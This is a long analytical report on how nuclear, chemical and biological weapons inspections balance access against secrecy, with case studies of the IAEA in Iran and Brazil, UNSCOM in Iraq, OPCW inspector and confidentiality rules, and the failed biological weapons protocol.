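Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Agency itself first halted inspections, for safety and with Iran's agreement, and it had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency until its Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met.

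Iran was now claiming a much larger power, because its agreement lets it reject individual inspectors but not inspections. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. In September 2025, 122 inspectors were still designated for Iran, slightly more than in 2024, but they could enter only the Bushehr nuclear power station.

In August Iran proposed that the Agency request inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. For the bombed facilities, Iran would first submit a report and then negotiate over access. The Agency insisted on staying within the existing agreement. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo that nominally kept to that agreement. Iran promised to report on the bombed facilities and the material in them "at the earliest possible time", and the Agency would give notice of inspections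 elsewhere as usual. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) pointed out that the understanding set no timetable for inspections to resume.

The Agency tested the Cairo arrangement at once by giving notice of inspections in Tehran and Isfahan. Iran at first opened only the Tehran research reactor, and later three more facilities in the capital, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). France, Germany and Britain had triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran had warned it would suspend the arrangement in response. On 11 November Iran told the Agency that all cooperation depended on the Supreme National Security Council. Nine days later the Board passed a resolution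 asking for fuller reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the arrangement terminated the same day.

Iran chose which facilities inspectors could visit while the understanding was in force, and it continued to do so after the understanding ended. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the war, except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had visited none of the bombed facilities.

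The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped work a second time. The inspections since then have been at Bushehr, in early June and mid-September. In June, days after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) had reported a day earlier that Iran had ruled out inspections of the bombed sites. In August Eslami said inspectors could not enter those sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV.

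By November Iran held that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's acts, as Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

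Iran has a point, since one of the four governments demanding access had bombed the sites. But danger alone doesn't explain the refusals, because Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr site in June 2026 after reporting attacks there in March and April. Secrecy may explain more, since Iran has told the Agency that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations". A thorough inspection of a bombed plant would record what had survived, whichever inspector carried it out.

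The consequences are far more serious than those of any earlier refusal. When the first attack began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. The Agency is supposed to check such material every month, and by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. It has also never visited a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

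### The clause on repeated refusals

Grossi has publicly used the language of the clause on referring repeated refusals to the Board once, in a letter to Eslami on 31 October 2023. He wrote that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections in the way the clause describes. Eslami replied two weeks later that the claim "is not compelling and lacks any legal basis", but said he was "exploring possibilities" to meet Grossi's request.

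Grossi told the Board about this exchange in his next report. There is no public sign that the Board took a decision under the clause then or at any other time. When the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, it cited Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. A year later the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information and access. That resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention refused inspectors.

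The wording of the clause helps explain why. In 2007 the Agency itself announced that it had enough inspectors, which made it hard to argue that losing 38 had impeded anything. In 2023 Grossi wrote only of a risk, and Iran could point to a long list of inspectors it still accepted. It is much easier to show that refusals impede inspections when visits stop than when they continue with less experienced inspectors, which is the damage a state does by removing specialists.

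The Board may also have seen little to gain from a finding about the refused inspectors. In November 2022 it had declared it "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the uranium particles, and a year later Iran still had not done so. A second finding would have been just as weak a threat.

The clause may have had some effect as a warning. Iran accepted new inspectors in October 2023 and again in February 2024, and it might have accepted fewer if the Agency had stayed silent. But Iran was still defending the withdrawals in June 2024, and the Board had not ruled on whether losing a third of the core group impeded inspections.

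## Inspecting centrifuge plants without exposing their design

Iran objected to particular people entering its enrichment plants, but other governments with such plants worried more about what any inspector would see inside. In 1983, six countries agreed on common rules to address this concern, and Brazil raised the issue again in 2004.

### What the inspector has to establish

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily in a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need a few per cent. Uranium arrives at a centrifuge plant in steel cylinders, as a compound called uranium hexafluoride that turns to gas when heated. The gas enters rotors spinning at high speed, where the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall, and small tubes called scoops draw off the richer and poorer gas separately. One machine enriches the gas only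 slightly, so pipes link many of them into a cascade. The plant fills some cylinders with enriched product and others with the depleted leftovers, called tails.

The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons, and enriching uranium for fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent takes about 4,200 units of enrichment work, and going on to 90 per cent takes only 1,200 more. Hunt, in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants*, warns that a commercial plant licensed only for low enrichment could produce enough material for a bomb in a short time.

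The IAEA guide *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists three kinds of misuse that inspectors must be able to detect. The operator might divert declared uranium, enrich uranium above the declared level (especially to 20 per cent or more, which counts as highly enriched), or bring in unrecorded cylinders of uranium, enrich it and take the product away. According to the guide, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form within a year, and the production of 25 kilograms in highly enriched form within a month.

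Inspectors can detect that declared uranium is missing by weighing cylinders at the edge of the plant. Weighing reveals much less about the pipework inside, where an operator might connect cascades in series to enrich uranium further, or attach an undeclared cylinder. To check for these changes, inspectors have to enter the cascade hall or find a substitute for entry.

The hall also contains the equipment whose design is secret. A better rotor or bearing gives its owner a commercial advantage, and a government that copied the design could build a small plant and hide it. The United States had therefore persuaded the Dutch, West Germans and British to keep their centrifuge work secret, according to declassified records republished by Bunk. The IAEA exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it also has a reason to keep its inspectors from learning how the machines work.

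### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared a centrifuge enterprise with a plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. In PNNL's oral history *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant and its operators refused. He says inspectors could stay outside, but "you can't provide any assurances of non diversion or no higher enrichment". Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from government files that such disputes delayed a common approach to inspection for more than a decade.

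In November 1980 the three partners joined the United States, Japan and Australia, the other holders of the technology, in a project to settle the matter. The IAEA and Euratom inspectorates also took part. The partners disagreed among themselves, and by late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA over Almelo.

The American contribution of April 1981 shows how the group could narrow its options. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, began with what inspectors had to confirm at a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They then listed 290 combinations of instrument, purpose, location and working arrangement. They discarded 206 as irrelevant, ineffective or impracticable, and grouped the remaining 84 into ten candidate strategies. The main types were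 these:

| Strategy | How often inspectors would enter | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors carry instruments through the cascade area | Weekly to monthly | Exposes the most technology |
| Inspectors measure from the overhead crane | Weekly to monthly | Some instruments would not work from there |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors among the cascades | Quarterly to annually | Inspectors must be sure that nobody has tampered with the monitors |
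| Plant staff install or carry the instruments | Rarely or never | Inspectors must be sure where staff took each measurement |
| Monitors on the roof or in openings in the wall | Rarely or never | The plant's design had no such openings |

Gordon and colleagues warned that they had not yet established whether any of these would work. They did rule out having an employee carry a video camera around the hall on the inspector's instructions. The plant would control both the camera and the route, so the employee could film the wrong pipe and the inspector would have no way to know.

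Their order of work is useful well beyond centrifuges. They stated the question, asked which observations could answer it, and only then compared how much each observation would reveal. If they had started from what operators were willing to show, they would probably have chosen to monitor the roof and the wall openings, whether or not monitors there could detect anything.

The project concluded on 4 February 1983 in favour of limited-frequency unannounced access, under which inspectors may enter the cascade hall a limited number of times a year, on dates the operator cannot predict. Menzel (1984) published the details in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* and reported that the participants judged it the best solution. All six governments undertook to apply it to their own plants, so, as with the American and British offers of 1967, no operator would face inspections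 that its competitors escaped.

Durst and colleagues describe how such visits worked by 2009. The Agency told the national authorities that an inspector was coming and typically expected the inspector to be in the hall within two hours. Inspectors made between 4 and 14 such visits a year. Some countries did not allow them at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a dishonest operator could predict some of the times when no inspector would come.

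Staff can cover an instrument display in two hours, but rebuilding a cascade's pipework and removing the material it produced would probably take much longer. An inspector walks through the hall looking for unreported feed or withdrawal equipment, traces the pipes to see whether anyone has connected cascades in series, and compares the hall with an album of reference photographs. The album stays at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the Agency and the government. Plants generally do not allow surveillance cameras in the hall.

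Elena also holds a radiation detector against the pipes that carry the enriched gas. The project had recommended a "go/no-go" measurement, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The detector shows only whether the gas is enriched to less than 20 per cent, so she need not learn the exact figure. (Researchers have proposed similar yes-or-no checks for AI models.) The rules also allow inspectors to sample the gas itself, but plants seldom permit it.

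Elena never sees a rotor, a bearing or a scoop, because each machine's casing hides them. Durst and colleagues write that the Agency "DOES NOT NEED" to check these parts. Inspectors can't tell from how a rotor stays upright whether the plant is making uranium for weapons, but they may be able to tell from the route of a pipe.

However, the approach had a serious gap. As Boyer and colleagues point out, it covered diversion and over-enrichment but not undeclared feed. The 1981 American paper had listed excess production of low-enriched uranium among the things to rule out. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should address undeclared material, which may explain why the final approach left it out. The main danger in limiting inspectors to what the agreed questions require is that, if the parties omit a question, nobody chooses an observation to answer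 it.

### Brazil's panels at Resende

Brazil was not part of the 1983 agreement. Its navy had developed centrifuges for a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, which was to make fuel for the country's two nuclear power stations. Inspectors who visited in early 2004 found parts of the site and its equipment covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. In April, staff let them watch uranium arriving and leaving but hid many of the centrifuge components.

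According to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004), the Brazilian government said the technology had taken twenty years of research and cost a billion dollars. It described a design in which magnets hold both ends of the spinning part, so neither end touches an axle. TerraDaily reported that the Brazilians believed nobody else had managed this.

The IAEA asked for a better view of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). But much of what an inspector needs to know depends on the pipes between the centrifuges, and this made it possible for Brazil and the IAEA to reach an agreement.

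On 18 October Brazil announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves while other components stayed behind panels. Three inspectors came the next day to test this arrangement. Their task included judging whether the restrictions would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). A team returned from 16 to 18 November to check the plant against its declared design.

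Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's Director General, announced an agreement on 25 November that he said would let the Agency verify the plant without risking industrial espionage (China Daily, 2004). The agreement appears to have used the same arrangement as the October visit, when inspectors could see the pipes but not the centrifuges. Brazil and the Agency still had to decide how often inspectors would come and how many samples they would take (Agência Brasil, 2004). *Brazil develops own uranium enrichment technology* (Planonow, 2006) reported that the centrifuges began operating on 5 May 2006.

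Critics thought Brazil was asking for special treatment. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the Agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that the screen would make the Agency's job harder, "if not impossible", and that the Agency had a long record of protecting commercial secrets. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reported persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding a design it had obtained covertly, possibly from Germany or Pakistan.

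Odair Dias Goncalves, who headed Brazil's nuclear energy commission, replied that "we never denied access". He said inspectors had accepted the same kind of panels at the country's pilot enrichment plant. The foreign ministry added that nobody had ever questioned Brazil's compliance with its treaties, according to Agência Brasil. Brazil also argued that inspectors could see everything that entered and left the plant.

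This last argument is the weakest, because seeing declared traffic doesn't rule out undeclared feed or a change in the pipework. But the comparison with ten other plants is also inconclusive, since inspectors there did not see inside the machines. Brazil probably also hid the outside of the casings, whose dimensions might help an expert estimate a machine's performance.

The Agency's inspectors must be able to judge how much a plant can produce, and they normally do so by walking the length of the hall. The panels made it harder to count machines and might have hidden an extra pipe. The settlement was therefore reasonable if the panels left every connection in view, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether they did. Seeing the machines might also have shown whether the rumours about where Brazil got its design were true, but the Agency did not need to know that to check what the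 plant was doing with uranium.

### Evidence without a view of the machines

Since 1996 the Agency has also used environmental sampling in cascade halls. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium enriched above the declared level. The sample contains no information about the shape of a rotor, but it can reveal past activity, because traces may remain after an operator has put the pipes back as they were.

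Inspectors can tell from a particle that enrichment reached a certain level, but not how much uranium reached it or why. Either a brief disturbance in a plant or deliberate production can leave such a particle, which is why Iran's explanation for its particles mattered in 2023. Swipes are also poor at detecting undeclared feed, because if an operator secretly makes extra uranium at the normal level, its particles look like those from declared production.

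Unattended monitors can work between visits. The Agency's Continuous Enrichment Monitor sits on a product pipe and detects highly enriched uranium in the gas. It would miss gas that left through a different pipe, and a test for high enrichment cannot detect extra production at the normal level. By 2009 it had seen only limited use, and it needed a new radiation source every two or three years.

Inspectors can also use scales to monitor the process from outside the hall. Operators already have load cells, which weigh cylinders continuously as they empty and fill. *The real time mass evaluation system* uses simulations to show how undeclared operation would disturb the balance between gas going in and gas coming out. An operator could defeat such a system by attaching a cylinder at a point without a scale, so inspectors still have to look for hidden connections.

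To detect undeclared feed, the Agency combined random inspections with what it calls a mailbox, a running electronic record of cylinder movements that the operator submits. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the record with the cylinders they find. An operator with an unrecorded cylinder has to remove it before an inspection it cannot predict. A field trial at Gronau, in Germany, showed that this was practical. But Durst and colleagues estimate that there are only three to six short-notice inspections a year, so an operator might bring in a cylinder and remove it between them.

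An instrument may also record more than an inspector would see. In newer plants the Agency has used a laser scanner to check that the building matches its declared design. The scans capture very fine detail, so the Agency and the plant need strict control over who stores them. Choosing the least revealing observation requires considering everything the instrument records as well as what the inspector wants to know.

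Even honest measurements leave some uncertainty. Boyer and colleagues assume an error of 0.2 per cent in a plant's yearly uranium accounts, the smallest the Agency expects. In a large plant, that amounts to 152 kilograms of uranium-235, about twice the loss the Agency wants to detect. To avoid false alarms, the Agency sets its threshold at three times the error, so an operator who removed about 456 kilograms would have an even chance of passing that test, though other checks might catch the theft. More accurate scales and laboratory analyses would reduce this error, but letting inspectors see the rotors would not.

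## Inspectors in Iraq and in the chemical industry

The centrifuge rules limit what an inspector can see, but they matter less if the inspector reports to someone outside the inspectorate. Two other inspectorates handled that risk in opposite ways. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for weapons from 1991 to 1998 with experts lent by governments, and Iraq had no agreed right to refuse any of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, employs its own inspectors, and each member state can reject individual inspectors on the OPCW's list.

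### Experts on loan

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and the Council created UNSCOM for the rest. No international inspection system existed for those weapons, and the UN had too few experts of its own. According to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, most inspectors came from national laboratories and from the advisers to governments negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The inspectors' governments kept paying their salaries, while UNSCOM paid for travel and living costs.

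Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's press officer, was himself on loan from the British Foreign Office, which he said had offered him the job and paid him to do it (interview for the Yale-UN Oral History, 2001). Borrowing staff from governments was faster than recruiting them through the UN, for example when UNSCOM needed someone to interpret aerial photographs for six months. Buchanan conceded that the teams leaned towards English-speaking Western countries, but said those governments had the expertise and were willing to help, while many others had declined to send anyone.

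Iraq agreed to the terms of inspection in an exchange of letters in May 1991, reproduced by the United Nations. Inspectors could enter and leave the country without restriction, go to any site, copy any record and take samples abroad for analysis. The UN would tell Iraq the experts' names, but nothing in the letters allowed Iraq to object to them. For each inspection, Iraq would learn only the team leader's name and roughly how many people were coming. Few governments would volunteer for such terms, but Iraq had just lost a war and could not freely sell its oil until it had disarmed.

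### The attempt to exclude Americans

On 29 October 1997, Iraq said it would cooperate with UNSCOM only if no Americans took part in its work inside the country. It also objected to the American U-2 aircraft that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM, calling it a spy plane. Over the next ten days, Iraqi officials turned Americans away at the airport and blocked teams that included them, according to a United Nations press release (1997).

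*Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) reports that only six of the roughly 40 inspectors then in Iraq were American. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, claimed that Americans made up almost a third of UNSCOM's total staff of about 180. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, put their share at 14 per cent, behind Chile's 22 per cent. According to IPS, Aziz argued that no single country should dominate an international body, especially a country whose government was hostile to Iraq. Butler answered the claim about numbers but not the wider complaint, because a country can also dominate an inspectorate through the aircraft and intelligence it supplies.

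Butler refused to let a member state decide who carried out the UN's work. If Iraq could exclude Americans today, he said, it could exclude the British tomorrow. When Iraq expelled the six Americans on 13 November, he withdrew everyone else except a skeleton staff in Baghdad. He said that continuing without the Americans would have completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him. China and Russia reportedly criticised the decision, and the Commission lost more than a week of inspections because of it. Iraq had already moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and someone appeared to have covered or tampered with cameras. Iraq said it had moved the equipment to protect it from an American attack.

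Iraq may have hoped to divide the Security Council. In October, five of the Council's 15 members, including China, France and Russia, had abstained on a resolution threatening Iraqi officials with a travel ban. After Iraq singled out the American inspectors, all 15 members voted to impose the ban. Russia then brokered a deal, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned on 21 November. Iran's refusals in 2023 had a very different result because its safeguards agreement allowed it to refuse inspectors.

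But in January 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating with another team because it had too many American and British members, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Iraq also declared eight "presidential sites" off limits, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had to go to Baghdad in February to negotiate special procedures for entering them. By August, Iraq had stopped nearly all substantive disarmament work with the Commission. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and they never returned.

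### What American intelligence took from the inspections

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying since 1991. In early 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to listen to the communications of Iraq's security services. Unnamed American officials then told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March, the Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without UNSCOM's knowledge.

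Buchanan distinguished the charge in these reports that UNSCOM knowingly collected intelligence for the United States from the charge that American agencies used its work as cover without telling it. Butler denied authorising any such thing and said that, if it had happened, it was clearly very wrong. Scott Ritter, an American who had been one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, alleged that it had happened in the later years. Buchanan called the newspaper reports well researched and noted that the American government had not denied them, but he did not know how much was true. Jean Krasno, who interviewed Buchanan and was writing a book on UNSCOM, maintained in it that there was no evidence of spying.

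It is undisputed that UNSCOM shared information with governments by design, because it needed them to analyse what it found. After an inspection, a debriefing unit called Gateway questioned the team and passed what it learned to several governments, which sent their analysis back to UNSCOM. The United States Air Force flew the U-2. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM before Butler, acknowledged that inspectors might take some information home to their governments. Buchanan thought this was impossible to police.

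Krasno suggested judging the matter by purpose, so that using information to disarm Iraq was legitimate and using it to help kill Saddam Hussein was not. The test is sensible but very hard to apply, because the organisations hiding the weapons were largely the intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected the president. From late 1995, UNSCOM concentrated on these organisations, which were concealing documents and equipment from it. An intercepted conversation about moving a lorry full of files could help an inspector find the files, or an air force find the president's guards. Once a copy of the intercept had reached Washington, UNSCOM could not control its use.

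Placing undercover agents on the teams would be much more serious than an inspector talking with former colleagues. The officials' anonymous admissions are fairly strong evidence that the United States did so, but the evidence that UNSCOM's leaders knew is weaker. Iraq's charge was therefore at least partly right, although that did not make its weapons declarations honest. Buchanan complained that the affair had discredited thousands of people who had done dangerous work in good faith.

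### UNMOVIC's answer

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Its staff were UN employees, paid by the UN and bound to take no instructions from governments. Iraq supplied the money, through a 0.8 per cent share of the oil revenue that the UN controlled. UNSCOM had received the same share since 1996, and after a few years it was taking in more than it spent, so it could probably have afforded to pay its own experts by then.

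UNMOVIC also took over most of the training from governments and added lessons on Iraqi culture, history and politics. Blix promised that national intelligence services could give the inspectors information but would get none in return, according to the Arms Control Association.

These rules made recruitment harder, because national laboratories still employed many of the best weapons specialists, who now had to leave their jobs or take leave to join. The rules also gave governments less reason to share secrets with a body that gave nothing back. Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports that inspectors made more than 750 inspections at 550 sites within four months of entering Iraq in November 2002. During this period, governments were alleged to have withheld some useful intelligence. The one-way rule may have contributed, but the governments may simply have had little to share. Ekéus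 later described their intelligence from the years without inspectors as meagre and largely guesswork, according to UNA-UK.

UNMOVIC's full history of Iraq's programmes contained details that could have helped others make weapons, so in 2006 it published only a summary.

### Rehearsals with the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection, because many ingredients of weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. An inspector at a thiodiglycol plant needs to know how much it makes and where the product goes. A competitor would like to know those things too, along with the plant's catalysts, costs and customers.

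Before they finished the treaty, many governments held trial inspections at their own factories and military bases in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with one group acting as inspectors and another as hosts. A list of negotiating papers from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments wrote the treaty, includes a Spanish report on one such trial in June 1992. British trials at sensitive military sites helped develop managed access, which the IAEA later adopted in its Additional Protocol. Hosts could learn from the trials what they really needed to cover, and inspectors could learn which covers would prevent them from answering their question.

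Chemical companies took part in the trials and advised the negotiators. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the finished treaty and urged the Senate to approve it. Better protection for secrets was one reason. Another was that the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies would have lost sales if the United States had not joined.

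### Thirty days to object

The rules on choosing inspectors are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. Suppose Elena, the Chilean chemical engineer, now works for the OPCW. The organisation sends every member state a list giving her name, nationality, rank and experience. Each government must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject her in writing, with or without a reason. If a government does not reject her, she is designated as an inspector for that country. The government must also give her a multiple-entry visa within the same 30 days, valid for at least two years.

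A government can also object later, as it can with an IAEA inspector, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the government may not seek to remove anyone named on the team. Suppose a government's objection to Elena arrives on 1 June, and on 20 June the OPCW announces an inspection with her on the team. She still takes part, because the 30 days have not passed. A government therefore cannot wait to learn where the inspectors are going and then remove the one who knows that kind of plant.

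The rule protects the current inspection better than it protects Elena's career there. If she asks awkward questions in June, the government can object afterwards and have her removed by August, so she has the same reason as an IAEA inspector in Iran to be gentle.

The Convention's clause on excessive refusals is stronger than the IAEA's. The Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, if refusals leave too few inspectors or "otherwise" hamper the organisation's work. The refusals need not be repeated. The loss of a few specialists could count even if many other inspectors remained, a point on which Iran and the IAEA disagreed in 2023. But the Director-General still has to judge that the work has suffered, and the Council is made up of governments that can refuse inspectors themselves.

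The most intrusive procedure is the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in that member's territory. Part X of the annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires inspectors specially designated for this work and excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states. The inspected government learns the location and the inspectors' names in the same notice, at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. By then it is too late to have an inspector removed.

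The accusing state may propose its own observer to accompany the team. The inspected state is expected to agree, and the final report records any refusal. The treaty thus separates the inspectors who judge the evidence, who must come from neither side, from the observer, who reassures the accuser that they judged it properly.

Once at the site, the team negotiates over what it may see. The host must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Until then, inspectors can watch the exits and search departing vehicles under managed access. Inside, the host may lock away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or let only one inspector into a particularly sensitive room. It may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed weapons chemicals or their traces are present. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion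 in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The annex also takes account of property rights and constitutional limits on searches, such as the U.S. Constitution's restrictions on searching private premises. A state may not use these protections to hide a violation. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is unknown how well these rules work in a real dispute.

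### Keeping a company's secrets

A second annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, covers what inspectors learn. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks its release could cause damage. The OPCW uses three grades of confidentiality (Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected), and under OPCW (2008) guidance the state that submits the information makes the final choice of grade. A government can therefore overclassify harmless records to make them harder to use, but it must still show inspectors what the treaty requires.

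Plans and photographs needed only for inspections of one plant may be kept locked up at that plant. Inspectors may not keep notes on anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty. At OPCW headquarters, staff are supposed to store records in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as their work allows, and each job description states which confidential information the holder may see. At least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about a country, the OPCW must tell that country's government. This rule also applies to analysts who read inspection reports but never visit a plant.

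Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. The annex separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit, so an inspector's basic duty continues after the agreement expires. Some production methods may lose their value within five years. Neither the annex nor the five-year term stops a former inspector from working for a competitor.

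If a government alleges a leak, the Director-General must promptly investigate. An employee who broke the rules faces discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General may waive their immunity so that a court can hear the case. Some country must then be willing to prosecute, as at the IAEA.

The company that lost the secret has no claim against the OPCW, because the annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. The IAEA's model agreement, by contrast, lets a state claim for damage. For disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, the OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission appointed by its member states. The Commission was still meeting every year in 2025, when the Deputy Director-General told it that strict secrecy was essential because the inspections were so intrusive (OPCW, *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of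 the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

An inspected government receives the team's preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. It may attach comments to the final report but cannot rewrite it. The report contains only facts relevant to the treaty and stays confidential, so people who live near an inspected plant may never learn what the inspectors found. The OPCW may publish general information if its governing bodies decide to, but it needs the consent of the state concerned to publish anything more specific. Other member states receive the declarations they need to judge one another's compliance and must protect them at the assigned level of confidentiality.

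### Samples that may not leave the United States

Samples are the hardest thing to reconcile with secrecy, because a flask taken from a reactor may contain the product, the catalyst and every impurity, and a good laboratory could work out much of the process from them. The Verification Annex therefore calls for analysis at the plant where possible. The host's staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep a duplicate. But the inspectors can send samples to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary, and at least two laboratories must then test them. Outside testing is useful when the team's portable equipment gives an unclear result or the host disputes the result.

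The United States accepted the treaty but not its provision for testing samples abroad. In 1997 the Senate made its approval conditional on a presidential assurance that no sample taken in the country would go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress made the ban law the following year. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

An American laboratory approved by the OPCW could still test an American sample. But a government that suspected the United States would have to trust American laboratories, and two laboratories in one country check each other less convincingly than two in different countries. The ban protects formulas, but it also gives other states a reason to demand the same. Exporting samples but restricting the tests to the listed chemicals, as the rules for challenge inspections already allow, would have been less harmful, though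 companies would have had to trust the laboratory not to run other tests.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The 2001 draft combined declarations by laboratories and factories, a limited number of visits to them, and investigations when a state suspected a violation.

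On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes to its wording. He said the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would endanger national security and confidential business information. American drug companies had long opposed routine visits. The European Union and many others had been ready to continue, but the negotiations collapsed without the United States.

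The two American objections were hard to meet together. Letting companies cover more equipment would have made the visits less useful for catching a cheat, while giving inspectors more power would have exposed more secrets. This conflict is sharper in biology than in chemistry. The same fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and an operator can clean it within hours, so an inspector learns little from the tank and wants to see the records and the organisms. But a specially bred microbe may be the most valuable secret in a drug company's building. Anyone who steals a few living cells can grow more, so a single theft is enough, as with a model's weights.

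Still, concerns about secrecy alone did not have to defeat the protocol. Chemical companies had raised many of the same concerns, then helped write rules they could accept. They had a commercial reason to want their country in the chemical weapons treaty, while the drug companies had no comparable reason to support the protocol. The Bush administration also doubted that the protocol's inspections would work at all.

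### The price of each arrangement

UNSCOM was largely independent of the state it inspected. Iraq could not choose the team, and when it tried, the Security Council imposed a penalty within two weeks. In exchange for this independence, UNSCOM depended on the states that lent it people, aircraft and analysis, and it lost the secrecy of what it collected. The arrangement was very productive while those governments agreed. After the reports of spying appeared, any government could plausibly say that letting in the inspectors meant letting in the CIA.

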